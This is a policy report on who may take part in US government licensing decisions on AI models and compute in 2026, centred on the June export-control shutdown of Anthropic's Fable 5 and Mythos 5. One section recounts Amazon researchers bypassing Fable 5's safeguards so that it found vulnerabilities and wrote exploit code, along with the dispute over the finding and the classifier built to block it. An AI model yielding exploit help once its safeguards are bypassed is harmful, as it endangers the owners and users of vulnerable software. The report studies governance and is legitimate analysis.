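# Third-party participation in licensing decisions on AI deployment and compute

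## What is being licensed, and who the third parties are

An AI licence is government permission that a company needs in order to lawfully release an AI model, or to lawfully obtain the computing power to build and run one. Governments also license nuclear reactors, broadcasters, medicines and arms exports, and in those fields the law sets out what the applicant must show and who else has a say. Lawmakers have barely begun to decide who else has a say in AI licensing. Third parties are everyone other than the applicant and the licensing authority. They include competing developers, cloud companies, customers, researchers, campaign groups, residents near data centres and foreign governments, all of whom may know something the authority does not or may be harmed by its mistakes.

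No US federal statute requires a licence to release an AI model, and President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 on the subject expressly disclaims any such requirement. Within four weeks of the signing, however, his administration had used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models and had persuaded OpenAI to withhold its newest model from the general public.

### Licences and the instruments that resemble them

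A company needs a licence when it cannot go ahead until officials approve. An instrument that lets the company proceed if officials do nothing is not a licence, even if it gives them a lot of influence.

Under a registration or reporting duty, a company tells the government what it is building and can proceed without waiting for approval. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed such a duty for very large training runs, those above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that go into training a model). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵.

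In an audit, an outside examiner compares a company's conduct with a standard and reports the findings, often to the company's own board. Six companies have promised audits under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

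Under voluntary review, a company lets officials test a model but keeps the right to release it whatever they find. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in 2024.

An emergency order is a temporary restriction that officials impose on a model because they believe a danger is imminent. No application precedes the order, officials act fast, and the model may already have millions of users. Outsiders therefore have less time to contribute than in other licensing decisions, even though their information may matter more.

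AI licences come in two kinds. A deployment licence allows its holder to release a model, or keep it available, to the public or a defined group. The nearest US example is the export-licence requirement that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. It led to a shutdown that lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. A compute licence allows its holder to buy, export, host or use large amounts of AI computing power. For example, a US chipmaker needs one to ship its most advanced AI processors to China.

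The difference affects who has useful evidence. An official deciding on deployment wants to know what a finished model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and anyone with access to the model, or to one like it, can test that. An official deciding on compute often has no model to examine, so the evidence is about the buyer: who owns it, what it intends to run, and whether the chips will end up somewhere else. As De Mooy points out, exporters of computing hardware can also work out in advance whether they need permission, because the government publishes performance thresholds. No such public threshold exists for models.

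### Who the third parties are

Third parties differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. A licensing authority has to judge both, because the best-informed third party may also have the strongest motive to mislead.

| Third party | What it is likely to know | What it is likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | How comparable models fail, and which jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) work | Protection from an industry-wide accident; delay for a competitor |
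| Cloud providers | Who runs what on their machines, and signs of misuse | The developer's custom, without liability for its models |
| Business customers | How the model behaves inside a bank, hospital or software product | Uninterrupted service, and early warning of defects |
| Independent researchers | Results of tests that the developer did not commission | Access to models and freedom to publish |
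| Civil society groups | Effects on consumers, workers and civil liberties | Disclosure, and rules that match the group's cause |
| Affected communities | Local costs, such as a data centre's demand for power and water | Protection, compensation or a different site |
| Other governments | Intelligence about misuse, and their own test results | Early access, security, advantage for their own industry |

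A company can fit more than one row. Amazon, whose warning preceded the June action against Anthropic, sells Anthropic computing power, owns a stake in it and makes competing models. Such a company counts as a rival developer here because its other ties do not remove its motive to see a competitor delayed. Those ties may weaken the motive, though, because an investor loses money when the applicant cannot sell.

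Some third parties want a licence granted. Customers can suffer as much from a refusal as from a bad approval. De Mooy describes businesses that learned without warning, during the Anthropic shutdown, that the government could switch off a critical supplier and that there was no defined process for restoring it. A procedure open only to objectors would exclude such customers.

Companies also have interests in the rules themselves, before anyone files an application. On the day of Trump's June order, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the proposal to a probable mix of real concern about safety and commercial interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms and could shut cheaper Chinese open-source models out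 of the US market. This inference about motive does not count against the proposal's merits, but it does mean that an authority should expect established developers to argue for entry requirements they can meet.

### Five forms of participation

Outsiders can take part in a government decision in ways that range from a letter to a lawsuit. In rising order of strength, they are:

1. **Sending information.** Anyone can give officials a test result or a warning. Officials generally need not reply, act on it or tell the applicant.
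2. **Commenting.** The authority publishes a proposal and invites written views by a set date. When a US agency makes a rule by this route, it must answer the significant comments in explaining its decision.
3. **Petitioning.** The outsider asks the authority to act, or to refrain from acting, without waiting for an invitation. The best-known US form is the citizen petition to the Food and Drug Administration, which is open to any interested person and to which the agency owes a response.
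4. **Intervening.** The outsider joins the proceeding as a party, with rights to submit evidence and to appeal. Entry is harder. In US nuclear licensing an intervener must first offer a contention, a specific and supported objection that adjudicators have to admit before they hold a hearing on it.
5. **Appealing.** The outsider asks a higher official, a tribunal or a court to overturn the decision. A court will first ask whether the challenger has standing, the legal right to sue, which usually depends on showing that the decision affects the challenger's own interests.

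Each higher level of participation places a heavier duty on the authority and gives the third party more power to delay the applicant. A researcher who emails an incorrect test result doesn't delay the developer, but a competitor with party status can delay it by months even when the objection fails.

The stronger forms of participation also require a formal process, since outsiders cannot comment on a proposal that the authority has not published, join a proceeding that does not formally exist, or appeal a decision that nobody has written down. The present US arrangements fall short for outsiders in this respect, partly because of how they came about.

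### From the 2023 proposals to Executive Order 14409

Licensing of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, first drew wide attention in 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance. It considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model as one means of enforcement. It also called for outside experts to examine models before release. Outsiders would supply evidence about a model but would have no right to oppose its release.

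Congress did not enact these proposals. Biden's order of that October went no further than reporting requirements, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The subject came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had an exceptional ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Over the following weeks, the White House drafted an order. One version would have given the government access to new models for 90 days, but Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

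The final text is Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section covers the release of models. Agencies must create a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses it. Agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

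Under the order, the government's access runs for up to thirty days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many accounts describe this as up to thirty days before release, without specifying release to partners. Partners can receive the model before the public does, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

Two further clauses of the order are relevant to third parties. Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c), a standard closing clause in executive orders, states that the order creates no substantive or procedural right that any party can enforce against the United States. Neither a third party nor a developer can therefore go to court on the basis of the order alone.

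The White House may have given up little by including the disclaimer in section 3(c). A writer in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system without either an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary on Mondaq, is more guarded about the result, describing an arrangement that falls short of mandatory approval but seems intended to achieve something similar through voluntary participation.

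### The GPT-5.6 preview and the argument that this is licensing in fact

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026. That day it released them only to a small group of partners, which its announcement said was at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that the federal government had vetted the recipients, while OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials chose the partners or just learned who they were. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

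In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. He argues that the steps together give the president the powers of a licensing authority, namely control over the standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public may have it. In his account, developers comply because they have seen that the administration can force models off the market. It did so to Anthropic's models, using export controls, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to its limited preview.

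Some on the right share this view with the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval regime on the day OpenAI announced its preview.

The administration describes its policy differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet that accompanied the order, presents the policy as a measure to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defence. In August an official still referred to "the voluntary framework". Jay Clayton, who has led the administration's AI task force since October, speaks of candid dialogue between companies and government that keeps officials informed without "holding people back".

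On a strict definition of a licence, the administration has the stronger argument. OpenAI received a request, and nobody has identified a law that it would have broken by refusing. Conner infers the company's reasons for agreeing from the timing. In the statements he quotes, OpenAI mentions no threat, and RANE reports the company's explanation that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. But his inference is reasonable, because the government had just shown that it could make a model's release unlawful at short notice. A developer deciding whether to honour a request would be foolish to ignore that.

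The label matters to third parties because a licensing statute would normally require an application, a record, reasons and some route to a court, which would give outsiders something to comment on or appeal. A request that a company chooses to honour comes with none of these. OpenAI's customers and competitors were as exposed to the two-week delay as they would have been under a licence, but they had no formal way to support it, oppose it or correct the facts behind it.

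### What outsiders can and cannot see

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not release the contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Those three firms compete with one another, so rivals were able to comment on the rules, by invitation and in private. The next day officials went through the finished text with industry, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the participants include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as well as the three firms that saw the draft.

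Smaller developers had less access. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. But Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open-source models, had staff in the August meetings. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the framework as unreleased.

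Some parts of the process are secret by law and others by choice. The order requires a classified benchmarking process, and Axios reads it as classifying the capability threshold too, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, but the White House official told Axios that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

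An outsider can therefore read the order, follow what companies announce and rely on leaks. The outsider cannot find out:

- which capabilities bring a model under review, and what evidence the NSA director needs before designating it
- when the thirty days begin, what justifies an extension and what follows if time runs out
- how officials and developers pick trusted partners, a list that De Mooy put at roughly 100 organisations in August, with no published criteria
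- what a review found, or that it took place at all, unless the company or a journalist discloses it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish its findings on models' capabilities, according to Gizmodo. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the unit to stop publishing its assessments, De Mooy writes.

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some test methods secret, but she argues that the rest of the review process need not be secret. Export-control officials have for decades published the encryption key lengths and chip performance figures that trigger their rules while classifying how they assess the products. She wants the government to do the same for models. She also wants a fixed review period, after which release is the default, a written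 reason for every outcome, and annual figures on how many models officials reviewed and with what result.

Most of these protections are for the developer, which would receive notice of an adverse finding and could appeal to another part of government. The public would learn more, and researchers and small firms would know the criteria for early access, but none of her five questions covers whether outsiders could submit contrary evidence to the reviewers. Conner calls for mandatory disclosure, judicial review and access to the courts, but does not specify who could bring a case. Even critics of the process have paid little attention to the right of third parties to take part.

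### Changes since October 2026

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of senior officials under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can recommend a licence but cannot impose one. Its report to the president is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The subjects include standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times).

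The task force's leaders have publicly discussed reporting and audits. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering whether to make developers report incidents (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Scott Kupor, one of his vice chairs, suggested in an interview that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Neither proposal would make developers wait for permission. Bills on frontier models are before Congress.

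Most recently, task force members met on 3 December with the six companies in the White House Accord. The companies accepted the deadline for hiring auditors and a target of 31 January 2027 for independent board committees to review their compliance. Reports of the meeting mention no change to Executive Order 14409 and no publication of the August framework. US policy in early December thus consisted of a voluntary review with secret terms, a voluntary accord, and export powers that the government had used once against a released model.

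Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This outreach is the one new opening for outsiders. It lets them send information, but the task force has no stated duty to answer them. The companies have a more settled role. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that at the December meeting they agreed to coordinate their work under the Accord through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal safeguards.

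## A rival's warning and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic the day after Amazon warned officials about one of the two models the order covered. The main dates are firm, but much of the rest comes from unnamed officials and company insiders, who disagree about what each side asked for and why the government acted.

### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

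Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of approved organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber tasks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

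Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

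On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to White House officials. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat that cyberattacks pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

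On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm, the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 pm the public had lost access to Fable 5.

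### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. Commerce issues such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

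Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first provision is a poor fit for the order because Lutnick restricted people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

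A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only answers to their questions, not the source code or the model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training). Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that this reply is unpersuasive, since the rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera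 and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". These are commentators' opinions, and a court might defer to the government on national security.

### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Lutnick first relaxed them on 26 June, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

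Anthropic says that the controls on both models were lifted on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Other accounts differ. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the government "relaxed" the controls and that Lutnick confirmed the change. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks. The disagreement may be about Mythos 5, since on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend that model to more partners in the US and abroad. The dates for Fable 5 support De Mooy's count of nineteen days. The two-week figure fits only the first organisations to regain Mythos 5.

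During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick referred more broadly to "significant progress" and to the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier was enough to end the restrictions or the government also wanted the wider commitments.

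### Amazon's four roles

Amazon had several relationships with Anthropic at the time of the warning:

- **Investor.** Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to add up to $20 billion, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) gives $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. Both sets of figures add up to $33 billion, so they probably differ only on how much Amazon had already paid. Fortune also credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the preceding quarter.
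- **Cloud provider.** In April Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, a figure that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* takes from the company's share prospectus. Amazon's cloud customers could also use Fable 5 through its platform.
- **User.** Amazon was among the first companies in Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos to look for flaws in their own software.
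- **Competitor.** Anthropic warns investors that the big cloud companies compete with it through their own AI models and might favour those products, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Amazon has mixed interests as a user, in addition to its conflict as both an investor and a competitor. It has large systems to defend, so it has reason to fear a tool that helps attackers and also to want that tool for itself. Listing these interests therefore cannot show which of them, if any, led Jassy to speak.

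Amazon's conduct can also be read in more than one way. It told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy reportedly expressed concern about every developer's models, which would be surprising if Amazon only wanted to hurt one competitor. But Herrera and Nolan consider it almost certain that he knew Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. He could have guessed that officials would respond severely to a warning about Anthropic, though nobody has established that he expected export controls. Fortune offers the charitable explanation that the finding unnerved Amazon. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

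### Three points on which the accounts conflict

Much of the administration's version of events comes from a post by David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the post in detail, and Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) presents it alongside other accounts.

| Point in dispute | One account | Another account |
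|---|---|---|
| Did Jassy volunteer the warning? | Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he raised it himself on a call arranged for another subject | An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, Nolan reports |
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Sacks wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he declined | A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
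| Was the finding serious? | Sacks argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be anything else | Anthropic found that less capable public models could produce the same results |

Both accounts of Jassy's call could be true. Officials might have asked Amazon for its general view of Fable 5, and Jassy might then have mentioned the specific flaw unprompted. Nolan adds that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request. This would affect how much weight to give the warning. Officials who commission a test can put the same question to other companies, but if a company volunteers a result, it chooses what to report and when.

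Sacks presented his account of the alleged refusal as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Officials supported him on one point, telling Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Politico, Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials may have taken this as a refusal, while the company thought it was correcting a factual error. Anthropic probably could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. If it could not, withdrawing the models was the only way to comply in time.

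Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how serious Amazon's findings were. It reports that its older model Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the findings, also denied that they showed a jailbreak. She thought the researchers had asked for help that defenders need. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the findings.

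Anthropic and the administration were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what other models provide. The administration worried about what the researchers might have obtained, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell below the level of Mythos.

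Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. If this is right, Amazon's report was weak evidence of danger. A more serious bypass might still have been possible, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually.

### Other possible causes

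The administration already had complaints about Anthropic before Jassy called. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the order.

Later reports suggest that the suspicion concerned a Glasswing partner. According to the Washington Post, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecoms company. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified it as SK Telecom. Anthropic withdrew the company's access at the government's request before the June order. SK Telecom denies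 any link to China. An alleged business connection is a much weaker ground for alarm than a Chinese group breaking into the model, and the public evidence does not establish that the connection exists.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. If so, part of the government wanted this remedy before Amazon had tested the model. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The story makes Amazon look less responsible, so his ownership is a reason to want confirmation from another source, though it doesn't make the report false.

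A third possible cause is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the June order. No direct evidence contradicts him, but the suspicion persists because the order restricted only Anthropic.

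The timing makes Amazon's warning a likely trigger for the order, but the sources do not show that it was the only cause. Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, reports that the SK Telecom concerns "appear to have compounded" when Amazon reported the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The same report about a developer on better terms with the White House might have led only to a request for a patch.

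### Missing and disputed steps

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure. In its statement, it called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A bipartisan group of four House members raised similar concerns in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), dated 18 June. They asked Lutnick twelve questions, covering most of the steps one would expect before a government restricts a product.

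They asked first about the legal and factual basis. In his letter, Lutnick had given no reason for the restrictions, and Anthropic says that officials offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but a developer that has to guess at the basis may rebut the wrong document.

The members also asked who had evaluated the model and whether others had the same capability. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for them. His answer leaves open whether anyone in government had reproduced Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic reported only after the controls had ended that CAISI had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily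 strong.

Urgency is a poor excuse for omitting a comparison with other models, because a rough one would not have taken long. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's report described. The government did not have to accept the company's word, but its own testers could have tried the same prompts on publicly available models that afternoon.

Anthropic had about a day at most to reply, counting from the earlier talks that officials describe, and less if one counts from the 1 pm deadline. Officials who believed that millions of people could access a powerful hacking tool had some reason to act fast, since they could reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack. That reasoning supports a short deadline for the first decision, but it does not explain why lawmakers were still asking six days later who could restore access and by what criteria.

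Kessler testified that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off. The House members had asked more specifically whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that process. Kessler's general answer about is-informed letters does not resolve this. At the hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

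Customers had no hearing before or after the order. Organisations listed in the annex regained Mythos 5 first, and others had no published criteria they could use to argue for inclusion. Users abroad were in the same position. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to annul the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.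 It had to file a federal lawsuit to present its concerns, whereas Amazon had been able to raise its own with a cabinet secretary by telephone. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the practical benefit of an injunction.

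## Whether outsiders should take part at all

Outsiders already influence government decisions on AI models. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials before the June order against Anthropic took effect. A formal right to take part would give the same opportunity to people without access to senior officials, and would put everyone's comments on record. It would also take time and money, and the firms with the most of both might benefit most.

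### Three arguments for participation

An authority that licenses a complicated technology depends on other people for much of its information. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who wanted early contact with industry. Without it, he said, staff would consult textbooks and end up "writing rules that are ridiculous". Officials who assess AI models have a similar problem, since an applicant's rivals and customers may know of failures that the officials do not. This argument supports letting people submit evidence, but it gives little reason to let them appeal. It also favours people who are well informed over people whom the decision would badly affect.

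Another argument is that people who bear the risks of a decision deserve to be heard, even if they know nothing the authority doesn't. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2012) describes the claim that publishing a proposal and taking comments before deciding makes an agency's decision democratic, and therefore legitimate. On this view, a hospital that would lose a tool, or a household that would pay more for electricity, has a right to be heard without proving technical expertise.

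The third argument is that publicity restrains favouritism and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. If officials must publish a proposal and explain their decision, affected groups can spot problems and alert Congress. Yackee's review of the research, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), traces this idea to work by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in the 1980s. US courts reinforce this restraint because they may overturn a rule if the agency ignored important comments. De Mooy applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that without published criteria, officials' decisions rest on relationships and too often on politics. This argument supports requiring published reasons more than it supports granting outsiders party status.

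### Five objections and their answers

Outside participation takes time, and some people profit from the delay. Wagner and colleagues cite an estimate that court challenges delayed US workplace safety standards by two years on average. A trade association could save its members money by suing, even if it lost, because the suit could postpone their compliance costs. But an authority can limit delay without excluding outsiders. Yackee reports that agencies finalize proposed rules faster when Congress sets a deadline. She and Jason Webb Yackee have also disputed the common belief that procedure has badly slowed rulemaking. Rulemaking tends to move faster than many people think, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Federal process for making rules is democratizing*. A licensing authority could set a closing date for evidence and let its decision take effect while an appeal is pending.

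The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit participation, since a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers. That justifies withholding particular evidence, but an authority can usually still publish the question it is deciding and the outcome. De Mooy would let officials narrowly redact national security details from their written reasons.

Good evidence supports the objection that a right to participate, even when open to everyone, is more useful to those who can pay lawyers and engineers to exercise it. However, closing the process doesn't make resources more equal. It leaves private access as the only way to take part, and large companies have more of that too.

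Rivals may object for commercial reasons. That is a reason to make them disclose their interests and to let the applicant reply, but their evidence may still be true. Officials could have tested Amazon's finding themselves, whatever the company's motives.

Participation can also blur responsibility, because if an authority negotiates a licence with a dozen parties, the public may not know whom to blame for a bad one. US rulemaking has this problem at its final stage, when a White House office reviews significant rules after the comment period has closed, in a process that critics find opaque. According to Yackee, the text of rules that attracted lobbying at that stage between 2005 and 2011 changed by 18% on average. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that change was more likely when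 only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

The remedy is to keep the decision with one named authority. US law gives the public a right to comment on rules but does not require the agency to agree. For AI reviews, De Mooy proposes five permitted outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. If officials' written reasons listed the outsiders they had heard from, readers could see who made the decision and who influenced it.

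### Evidence from US rulemaking

Most research on participation concerns rules that apply to a whole industry. Researchers can compare the draft and final versions with what commenters wanted.

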